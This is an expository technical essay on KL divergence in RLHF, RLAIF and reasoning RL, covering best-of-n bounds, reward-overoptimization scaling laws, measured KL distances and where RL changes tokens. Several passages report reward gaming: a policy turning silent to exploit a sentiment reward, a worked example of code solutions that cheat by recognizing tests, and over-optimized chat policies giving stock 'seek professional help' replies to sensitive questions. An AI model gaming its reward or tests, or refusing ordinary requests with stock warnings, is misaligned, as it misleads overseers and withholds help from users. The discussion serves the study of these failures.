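The formula follows from ranking the starting model's responses by reward, with a response's position $u$ running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A response at position $u$ wins if the other $n-1$ samples all fall below it, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ samples could be the winner, so selection multiplies the response's probability by $n u^{n-1}$. The log of this factor is $\ln n + (n-1)\ln u$, and the KL divergence is its average over the winners. Since $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ over the winners, the divergence is $\ln n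 - (n-1)/n$.

By this formula, picking the best of 4 responses gives a KL divergence of 0.6 nats, the best of 16 gives 1.8, and the best of 1,000 gives about 6. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested optimization against a flawed reward model with $n$ up to 60,000, which is still only about 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is higher for 1. Best-of-n picks 0 only when all $n$ samples are 0, so as $n$ grows the policy almost always answers 1, and the true KL rises towards $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. But the formula grows without limit, and gives 5.9 nats at $n$ = 1,000.

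The formula fails when a response is likely to appear more than once among the $n$ samples. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a billion, the error at $n$ = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. Long free-form answers can easily meet this condition, but short factual ones often don't.

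This first proof assumed that no two responses share a reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same upper bound from the data-processing inequality under a weaker assumption that allows ties. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, including Beirami and Mroueh, 2025) also treats the formula as an upper bound that is tight only under some assumptions.

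Ties matter a great deal when rewards are either 0 or 1. Suppose the starting model passes a check 0.1% of the time, and we pick at random among equally good responses. Best-of-1,000 passes 63% of the time. Selection doesn't change the relative probabilities within the passing responses or within the failing ones, so the lower bound from the previous section is exact and the KL is 3.7 nats. The formula overstates the KL by 2.2 nats.

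An RL run that ends 6 nats from its starting model has moved about as far as best-of-1,000 sampling with a finely graded reward, but its reward may have increased much less. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n, and they conclude that KL is not a suitable way to compare how much optimization different methods have applied.

### Why the bound works in only one direction

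Although a given change in behaviour requires a minimum KL, a large KL doesn't imply that any particular behaviour has changed. The two terms that the bound leaves out, $D_{\text{with}}$ and $D_{\text{without}}$, can account for any amount of KL. If RL teaches a model to open every response with a phrase that the starting model used once in a thousand responses, the KL is at least 6.9 nats, even if the model solves the same number of problems as before.

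Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward and raise the KL without raising the score. They also suggest, without testing it, that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could substantially change behaviour within a small KL budget. The bound shows that this is mathematically possible.

Averaging over prompts can also hide changes. Suppose RL leaves a model untouched on 999 prompts in 1,000, and on the remaining one makes a one-in-a-million behaviour certain. The average KL is 0.014 nats per response. The event bound still holds for averages if $p$ and $q$ are the average rates over the same prompts, but here it rules out only that the behaviour has become common overall. To detect a change on a particular kind of request, one has to measure KL, or preferably the behaviour itself, on requests of that kind.

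### Is a policy near a known good base therefore safe?

A common argument for the KL penalty is that the starting model behaves acceptably, so a trained model kept close to it will too. Cohen and colleagues set out the reasoning before criticizing it: the penalty is high when a policy makes an improbable action probable, so very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy should remain very unlikely.

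A small enough KL divergence does limit how much behaviour can change. With a sequence KL of 0.01 nats, a behaviour that the starting model shows in 0.1% of responses can't exceed about 0.8%. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) bounds the rate of harmful responses using Pinsker's inequality, a simpler and weaker result under which no behaviour's rate can change by more than $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. This allows a change of 7 percentage points at 0.01 nats, and any change at 2 nats or more. The sharper bound, which gives the 0.8% figure, still limits some changes above 2 nats, but at 10 nats any behaviour that began in more than one in 22,000 responses could rise to 100%.

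A limit on KL divergence does almost nothing to protect good behaviour that was already uncommon. Setting $q = 0$ in the bound gives the minimum divergence needed to eliminate a behaviour, $\ln(1/(1-p))$. If the starting model adds a useful warning to 5% of its answers, removing the warning entirely can take as little as 0.05 nats. Removing a refusal that the model gives 99% of the time takes at least 4.6 nats.

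The argument also requires the policy to be close to the good model in total, and on the prompts that matter. PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, not from the initial one, so small steps can add up. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a robotics paper, gives a simple example. When the mean of a normal distribution moves in equal steps in one direction, the KL from the starting distribution grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step has a KL of 0.0001 nats, 1,000 steps lead to a distribution 100 nats from the start, although the individual KLs add up to only 0.1. Real training doesn't move in a straight line, so this is only an illustration. *ThinkSafe* notes that its analysis doesn't establish that preserving behaviour on one distribution of prompts preserves it on another.

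Ordinary testing of the starting model can support the safety argument only when the total KL is a few nats or less. If the model shows no bad behaviour in 10,000 test responses, the usual 95% confidence limit puts the true rate below about 0.03%. A behaviour with a rate of 0.03% can become certain with as little as 8.1 nats of KL. Each further nat of permitted KL multiplies the number of clean test responses needed to rule this out by 2.7, so at 20 nats developers would need well over a billion.

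Cohen and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty. We trust people, or some of them, to avoid certain acts, but the base model is only an imitation of people. Pretraining makes the KL divergence of the human distribution from the base model small, but a divergence in that direction barely penalizes the model for giving a little probability to things people would never do. KL divergence also has no triangle inequality, so the policy and the people can each have a small divergence from the base model while the policy's divergence from the people is infinite. In their proof, the trusted person never performs some action, while the base model and the policy both perform it with the same tiny probability.

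RL can then exploit that tiny probability. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of its data and more weight to simple ones. In an unprecedented situation, such an imitator still assigns some probability to the person it imitates switching to a simple new behaviour, so a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward within a modest KL divergence of the imitator. The bound on that divergence depends on how briefly the reward and the new situation can be described, and not directly on how much human data the imitator has seen. No real language model is such an imitator, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

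The conversation experiment tests part of the theory on a real language model. Mixtral-8x7B was the base model and also simulated the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. A silent student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. With a KL budget of 10 nats, the policy moved most of the way to silence, and with 20 nats it became silent. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's transcripts better than those of the 10-nat policies 85% of the time, and better than those of the 20-nat policies 89% of the time.

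A policy within 10 nats of the base can always do something that the base does only once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from the human data even though it was within 10 nats of the model trained on such data. The experiment is small, with six trained policies in the analysis, and the reward was deliberately imperfect, but it shows that a limit of 10 nats doesn't restrict a policy to what the imitated people would do.

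They suggest using a different imitator as the reference, one that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any still-plausible explanation of the data. This imitator asks for help when those probabilities add up to a small total. Staying close to it would guarantee staying at least as close to the person being imitated, but nobody has yet found a practical way to compute it.

A policy that rarely misbehaves can also do a lot of harm or gain a lot of reward when it does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers reward models whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very rare responses can receive enormous undeserved scores. A policy that gives such a response once in 1,000 times can have a very high average score and a tiny KL, with no real improvement. Bounded or light-tailed rewards rule this out. Mroueh proves that when the rewards of the starting model's responses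 have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with variance parameter $\sigma^2$, the average reward can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$. Reasoning RL with a 0-or-1 reward avoids this particular failure because the reward is bounded.

The safety argument is much stronger if the reward is unrelated to the bad behaviour. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) analyses the policy that best trades a checkable reward against a KL penalty. With a 0-or-1 reward, this policy raises the probability of every successful response by one factor and lowers the probability of every failure by another. If unsafe responses are equally common among successes and failures, their overall rate stays the same, however large the KL divergence. Otherwise, the covariance between safety and success limits how much the rate can change.

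Whether a model solves an equation is plausibly independent of whether it insults the user, but independence is much less plausible when cutting corners helps a response pass. Suppose a model passes a set of programming tests 10% of the time, and that 5% of its passing solutions cheat by recognizing the tests, compared with 0.1% of its failing ones. It then cheats in 0.6% of all responses. Among policies that always pass, the one with the lowest KL divergence from this model cheats in 5% of responses, and its divergence is 2.3 nats.

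## How far have RLHF and RLAIF runs moved their models?

The best-known measured distances come from experiments that OpenAI and Anthropic ran between 2019 and 2022, on models and tasks that are small by today's standards. They range from 6 to 250 nats per response. All are measured from the model on which RL began, usually a fine-tuned model rather than the pretrained base.

### The early runs

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style. They fine-tuned it on books, trained a reward model on human comparisons of its continuations, and then ran PPO. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, they therefore set a target KL and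 repeatedly adjusted β, by up to 2% at a time, to bring the measured KL toward it.

The target KL divergence from the reference policy was 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Each continuation had only 24 tokens, so these targets are high per token, at 0.42 and 0.25 nats. The reference policy was the fine-tuned GPT-2 with a temperature of 0.7 built in, which sharpened its distribution.

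In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained larger GPT-3-style models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Their main runs started from SFT models and used a β of 0.05. They also trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model while varying β. As the policies moved further from the SFT model, labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One policy ended 250 nats from its start. If its summaries kept to the length limit, that is more than 5 nats per token, and a typical token was about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model.

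*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports KLs typically below 100 nats for Anthropic chat assistants with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, trained with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001. At 100 nats, the penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward, a difference that moves the predicted chance that a person prefers one response over another from 50% to 52.5%. The researchers thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary.

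In the table, a dash means that the comparison has to rest on the coefficient.

| Run | Starting model | β | Response length | KL from start | What happened to quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations, Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 774M, fine-tuned on books | Adjusted during training | 24 tokens | 10 nats | Labellers preferred the policy to the starting model 88% of the time |
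| Descriptive continuations, Ziegler and colleagues | The same | Adjusted during training | 24 tokens | 6 nats | Preferred 86% of the time |
| Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 774M | 0.03 | Up to 75 tokens | — | Preferred 96% of the time, but the policy mostly copied sentences |
| Reddit summaries, main runs, Stiennon and colleagues | SFT models, 1.3B and 6.7B | 0.05 | Under 48 tokens | — | The 1.3B policy beat human-written summaries 61% of the time |
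| Reddit summaries, heavy optimization, Stiennon and colleagues | SFT model | Varied | Under 48 tokens | 250 nats | Worse summaries than under lighter optimization |
| Chat assistant, Bai and colleagues | Initial policies, 13M to 52B | 0.001 | Chat replies | Typically under 100 nats | Reward rose, then outran the score from a held-out preference model |

These rows are hard to rank by total KL because response lengths differ. If a chat reply has a total KL of 100 nats over 250 tokens, its KL per token is 0.4 nats, about the same as in the run on positive continuations.

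### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of KL. They explain this by considering a small change ε to the policy. KL is zero when ε is zero and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there and grows with ε². Reward grows in proportion to ε, because nobody had optimized the starting model for this reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL, and doubling the gain takes four times the KL.

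The lines for models of different sizes were also roughly parallel when the same preference model scored them all. If this holds in general, one could estimate a large model's score after RL from its score before RL and the results of training a small model with RL.

Bai and colleagues read the straight lines of reward against √KL as a sign that most of RLHF stays within the region where the small-change approximation works. They conjecture that in this region RL concentrates the model on part of what it already does and does not teach it new skills. The lines are weaker evidence of a small change than they may seem, because with normally distributed rewards, best-of-n sampling also gains reward roughly in proportion to √KL, even at large n, where the policy is far from the starting model. The lines do suggest that RLHF acts much like selection among the starting model's own responses, a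 resemblance that Bai and colleagues also point out. They guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward, and Mroueh later proved a ceiling of that shape for light-tailed rewards.

To test whether gains in the score that the policy was trained to raise were real, Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They optimized policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out score was lower. The researchers didn't consider the test conclusive, since two models trained on similar data can share mistakes.

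### Optimizing against a known judge

Fitting a curve takes hundreds of measurements, and human judgements are too expensive for that, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and on these labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and all started from supervised fine-tuning on InstructGPT's demonstrations.

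Write $d$ for √KL, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The gold score followed one curve under best-of-n and another under RL:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive, differ between the two methods, and depend on the proxy. The $a$ term is the gain one would expect if the proxy stayed equally reliable, and the $b$ term is the loss from exploiting its errors. The best-of-n score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at four times the KL at its peak. The RL score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak, so it declines more gradually past the peak.

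The best-of-n law is better supported than the RL law. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to $n$ = 1,000, or 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went to about 10 nats. They chose the RL form because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, but it can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies lowered $b$ smoothly and, under RL, left $a$ nearly unchanged, so a better reward model lets the policy move further from its starting point before quality falls. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

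One sampled question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes and debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely, and for this one the gold score was back up to 0.55 at $n$ = 30,000, where the top answer described potholes.

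Nearly all the RL runs had no KL penalty, so they show how fast a policy drifts from its starting point without one. KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as it does when a distribution moves steadily in one direction. PPO limits each update, which slows this drift but doesn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early did.

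Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this in their summarizers. At equal reward, labellers rated the two methods' summaries about equally, but the PPO policy was further from the SFT model. Some of the extra KL may be due to unfinished training rather than RL itself. Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward, which let them estimate the best reward attainable at each KL. PPO fell well short of it after 2 million continuations, the length of their main runs, but longer training closed most of the gap. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, RL and best-of-n looked much more alike, and RL reached a slightly higher peak.

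Developers often retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons and then continue RL. Gao and colleagues extended their law to this case without testing the extension. They assumed that $d$, not KL, adds up from round to round. Under that assumption, three rounds of 10 nats each would leave the policy 90 nats from where it started, not 30. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would raise the final gold score by $b\,d \ln k$.

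The gold model is only a convenient substitute for human labellers. It can't reveal the errors that labellers make, and because it is also a reward model, it may make some of the same errors as the proxies.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and its relatives also suffer from overoptimization, even though they skip the separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants with differently shaped losses, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

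Quality rose and then fell as KL grew, for all three methods. In the runs with looser KL constraints, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data, and KL kept rising after that. These methods train on a fixed set of responses, so a policy can drift a long way without generating anything.

Gao's RL law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in √KL, the form of Gao's best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the RL law. These data therefore support the rise and fall in win rate and the use of √KL as the scale, but they aren't enough to determine which of the two laws applies.

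Model size had a much larger effect than in Gao's experiments. Under the same constraints, the 1-billion-parameter model reached far higher KLs and started to deteriorate almost at once, whereas the largest model trained with IPO barely deteriorated. This may be because the policy in DPO is also the reward model, so a smaller policy gives a cruder reward. Gao and colleagues had found that performance peaks sooner with cruder rewards. Smaller models also relied more on length, a simple feature that often goes with preferred answers. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline.

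### How much distance can the data support?

The most recent revision of these laws ties the useful distance to the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a model with normally distributed rewards gives the following limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, σ the spread of the rewards, and $p$ the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the square-root law. The second holds because, in this model, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and carry no information about others. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies only about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the benefit of extra data grows very slowly. If the law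 is right, developers should let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of this that concerns data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with $n$ up to 8,192, which is about 8 nats from the base model. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak score, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

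The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. An $\ln M$ curve explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and the statistical test couldn't distinguish between the two. When the researchers added realistic noise, which flipped about a third of the labels, $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. With clean labels, the square root fitted the larger proxies better. It seems well established in this setting that gains grow very slowly with data, but the exact formula seems less certain.

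None of these experiments trained a policy. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tested only a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates ideal RL with a KL penalty, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work. RL has produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits best-of-n can't be applied unchanged to a PPO run.

### Runs on AI feedback

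Measured distances for RLAIF are much scarcer than for RLHF, and coefficients are a poor substitute. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares the two kinds of feedback, gives an objective with an optional KL term:

$$(1-\beta)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}})$$

Here β lies between 0 and 1 and also scales down the reward. Dividing the objective by $1-\beta$ gives the usual form with a penalty coefficient of $\beta/(1-\beta)$, so a β of 0.5 here is equivalent to a coefficient of 1 in the other papers.

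Even with identical notation, the same β can lead to different distances, because its effect depends on the scale and shape of the reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) tried to match pairs of PPO runs by their final KL. Runs whose reward was passed through a function that flattens out at high scores needed a smaller coefficient to reach the same KL, because a policy stops moving further once doing so no longer raises the reward. Results also vary by chance. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots final reward against KL from the SFT model for runs with many different coefficients, and the relation is noisy enough that more KL doesn't always come with more reward.

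The curve from Gao and colleagues may be the closest thing to an RLAIF distance curve. Their proxy reward models were trained entirely on another model's labels, so the runs were RLAIF in form, although the labelling model had itself learned from people. A judge that applies written principles could make different mistakes, and a policy's performance might then peak at a different KL.

### From the base model to the chat model

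Measuring the whole distance requires comparing a finished chat model with its pretrained base. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) does this using token ranks. The chat model wrote an answer, always choosing its most probable token, and at every position the researchers checked how highly the base model ranked that token given the same preceding text. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which Meta had trained with both SFT and RLHF, the chat model's choice was the base model's first at about 78% of positions and among its top three at about 92%. The tokens at the remaining 8% were mostly stylistic, such as those in transitional phrases and safety disclaimers, and were concentrated near the start of the answer.

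This change is small per token but compatible with a large sequence KL. In a 200-token answer, 8% of positions is 16 tokens. If the chat model gives each of them a probability near 1 and the base model gives each 2%, those tokens alone contribute about 63 nats. The method also conditions the base model on the chat model's preceding text at every step, and once an answer has begun in a helpful tone, the base model tends to continue in it. The result therefore shows that the base model can continue such an answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the base model would begin one.

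### Diversity and calibration

Optimizing for human approval narrowed some early models in unintended ways. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained by RL directly from GPT-2 copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers nonetheless preferred their output to human-written summaries, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check and usually true. The rates were only 6% and 30% when RL started from an SFT model, because rewarding copying had much less effect on a policy that could already paraphrase.

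Bai and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in chat. Many of their earlier policies answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. They attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, since a stock reply is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) measured the effect more systematically and found that RLHF made a model's responses to the same prompt much less varied than SFT did. Which stage reduces diversity most depends on the training recipe. RL has less diversity to remove if an earlier stage has already narrowed the model, as in the Olmo 3 Instruct models, where SFT and DPO removed most of the diversity and RL only a little.

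A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that, on a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points in the pretrained model to 7.4 after post-training. Calibration measured on the base model therefore doesn't carry over to the chat model. This damage may be easier to repair than a loss of diversity. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that an RLHF policy was badly overconfident on such questions, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 restored most of its calibration. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the model ranks the answers, so RLHF had mainly exaggerated the differences between their probabilities.

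## How far do reasoning runs move their models?

Reasoning RL seems to shift the average next-token distribution less than the early RLHF runs did. But the models' responses are often thousands of tokens long, so the divergence over a whole response can still reach hundreds of nats. The change is concentrated in a small share of tokens.

### The average shift per token

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base by RL and by SFT on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The RL run used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. It allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens and lasted 140 steps. For SFT, the researchers generated solutions with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept the correct ones. They trained one SFT model on solutions with long reasoning and another on direct answers.

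They then measured each model's KL divergence from the base. On MATH-500, which has 500 competition math problems, the divergence was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for the SFT model trained on direct answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. If these are averages in nats per token, the RL model moved about a fifth as far per token on MATH-500 as the GPT-2 policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained to write positive continuations.

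The RL model moved less than the direct-answer SFT model but improved more on MATH-500. Its score rose from 60.4% to 87.8%, while the SFT model reached 77.2%.

The RL model's training data contained only mathematics, and its KL on instruction following was less than a quarter of its KL on mathematics. For the SFT model, the ratio was about three quarters. KL measured on training tasks can therefore overstate how far a model has moved on other tasks, and can do so much more for one training method than for another.

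Token ranks showed a similar gap. Huan and colleagues generated responses with each trained model and checked how the base model ranked the same tokens. The average difference in rank was 0.98 places for the RL model and 10.6 for the direct-answer SFT model. In one word problem about the weights of imaginary objects, 15 tokens in the RL model's answer had changed rank, compared with 390 in an SFT model's answer. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the SFT model repeatedly checked its work and wrote a much longer answer.

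The experiment compares two ordinary training recipes and doesn't isolate the effect of learning from a reward. SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher than RL did, and it trained the model to imitate text from another model. The type of SFT data mattered too. On tasks that need little reasoning, the internal activations of the SFT model trained on long reasoning shifted by 38.2 on the researchers' scale, about as much as the RL model's (36.9). Those of the SFT model trained on direct answers shifted by 113.7.

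### Where the shift falls

An average of 0.084 nats could come from slight changes at every token or from large changes at a few. *Sparse but Critical* provides strong evidence for the second. The Qwen team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models that other researchers had trained from it with RL.

One of these models was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. DAPO skips prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and it raises the upper clipping threshold from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, which gives improbable tokens more room to become probable. The other model, from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, was trained with GRPO under tighter constraints.

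Each RL model wrote 32 answers to every problem in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard problems with short answers. At each position in these answers, the Qwen team gave the RL model and the base model the same preceding text and computed the JS divergence between their next-token distributions. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and at more than 98% for the SimpleRL model.

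DAPO's wider changes can't be attributed to the missing KL penalty alone, because the DAPO and SimpleRL runs also differed in their data and clipping. DAPO also improved the model far more. The base model solved 8.2% of the problems, the SimpleRL model 25.5% and the DAPO model 44.8%. In a better-controlled comparison, the Qwen team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO at both clipping thresholds. Large shifts were rarer with the lower threshold, but the largest ones were larger.

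The exact percentages depend on how the team measured divergence. For AIME, they kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of each distribution. If the base model gives a token 71% and the policy gives it 99%, both truncated distributions contain only that token, so their JS divergence is zero, even though the KL divergence between the full distributions is at least 0.29 nats. The team repeated the analysis with estimated full distributions and again found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions. Truncation therefore doesn't explain the overall pattern, but the 83% and 98% figures were calculated from the truncated distributions.

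Divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little towards the end. The Qwen team links the early shifts to choosing an approach, and the late ones to formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. But large shifts could occur anywhere in an individual response.

The base model was already confident at most of the positions that stayed the same, such as digits and operators in a calculation. The SimpleRL model differed from the base mainly where the base was uncertain, meaning that its next-token distribution had high entropy. The DAPO model also overrode some confident predictions. The base model's entropy therefore only partly predicts where RL will change it, especially if the training is loosely constrained.

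A token's identity is an even poorer predictor of where the two models diverge. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the models barely differed at most positions where it occurred.

RL mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions where the JS divergence between the base and RL models was above 0.1, the RL model's top token was also the base model's top token about 30% of the time. It was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of the DAPO model's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of the SimpleRL model's did.

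Those rare promotions can still account for much of the KL. If a token rises from 30% to 80% and the other tokens keep their relative proportions, its position contributes 0.53 nats. If it rises from 1% to 90%, the position contributes 3.8 nats, about seven times as much. The Qwen team suggests that such promotions may matter for reasoning, since they are more common in the stronger model.

As in the comparison of Llama-2 with its chat version, these rankings depend on text the trained model had already written, so they don't show how often the base model would have started such a solution itself.

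The change remained uneven as training continued. The Qwen team took responses from a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with earlier checkpoints of the same run. Divergence from the base rose throughout training, and the highest percentiles rose fastest. Shifts were similarly sparse in a Qwen3-8B model trained for nearly twice as many steps.

SFT changed Qwen2.5-32B at many more positions than DAPO did, and it raised divergence across the whole response. It also promoted improbable tokens more often. The SFT run made five passes over 42,000 reasoning examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. As in the study by Huan and colleagues, these examples came from a different model, so some of the extra change may reflect how unfamiliar the text was.

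### Swapping tokens between the two models

To find out whether these few positions account for the gains in accuracy, the Qwen team generated answers with both models at once, a procedure they call cross-sampling. In the forward version, the base model writes most of the text:

1. At each position, the software computes both models' next-token distributions, given the text so far, and the JS divergence between them.
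2. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the RL model supplies the next token. Otherwise, the base model does.
3. After a set number of interventions, the base model finishes the answer alone.
4. The researchers score the answers and repeat the test with a larger number of interventions.

In the reverse version, the RL model writes most of the text and the base model supplies tokens where the two differ. The thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 nats for the Qwen2.5-32B models. The table shows roughly how many swaps it took to reach the other model's accuracy, excluding swaps where both models chose the same token.

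| Test | RL model | Tokens inserted | Swaps per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL into base text | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base into RL text | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL into base text | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base into RL text | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |
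| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL into base text | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | Over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base into RL text | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | Under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL into base text | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | Over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base into RL text | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | Under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew. Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect, because each one changes the text that all later tokens depend on.

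Part of the forward result follows from the design. If the RL model supplies the token wherever the two models differ noticeably, the combined text must be much like the RL model's own. *Sparse but Critical* proves a version of this for a KL-based rule. If the RL model supplies the token whenever the token-level KL exceeds ε, the sequence KL of the mixture from the RL model is at most ε times the expected number of tokens left to the base model. A small enough threshold therefore guarantees a close match. The experiment's main contribution is showing that a few percent of tokens were enough.

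The forward test doesn't show that the base model could have made these choices unaided, because the RL model had to run at every position to determine where to intervene, and it then supplied the token. Pass@k comparisons address the separate question of whether the base model can reach the same answers through repeated sampling.

In the reverse test, accuracy collapsed even though most of the base model's tokens looked reasonable and many seemed interchangeable with the ones they replaced. On AIME 2025, it fell slightly below the base model's own level, so switching between models may itself reduce accuracy. The forward mixture with SimpleRL scored over 14% on AIME 2025, against 12.7% for the RL model alone, but with 30 problems and 32 answers to each, that difference could easily be chance.

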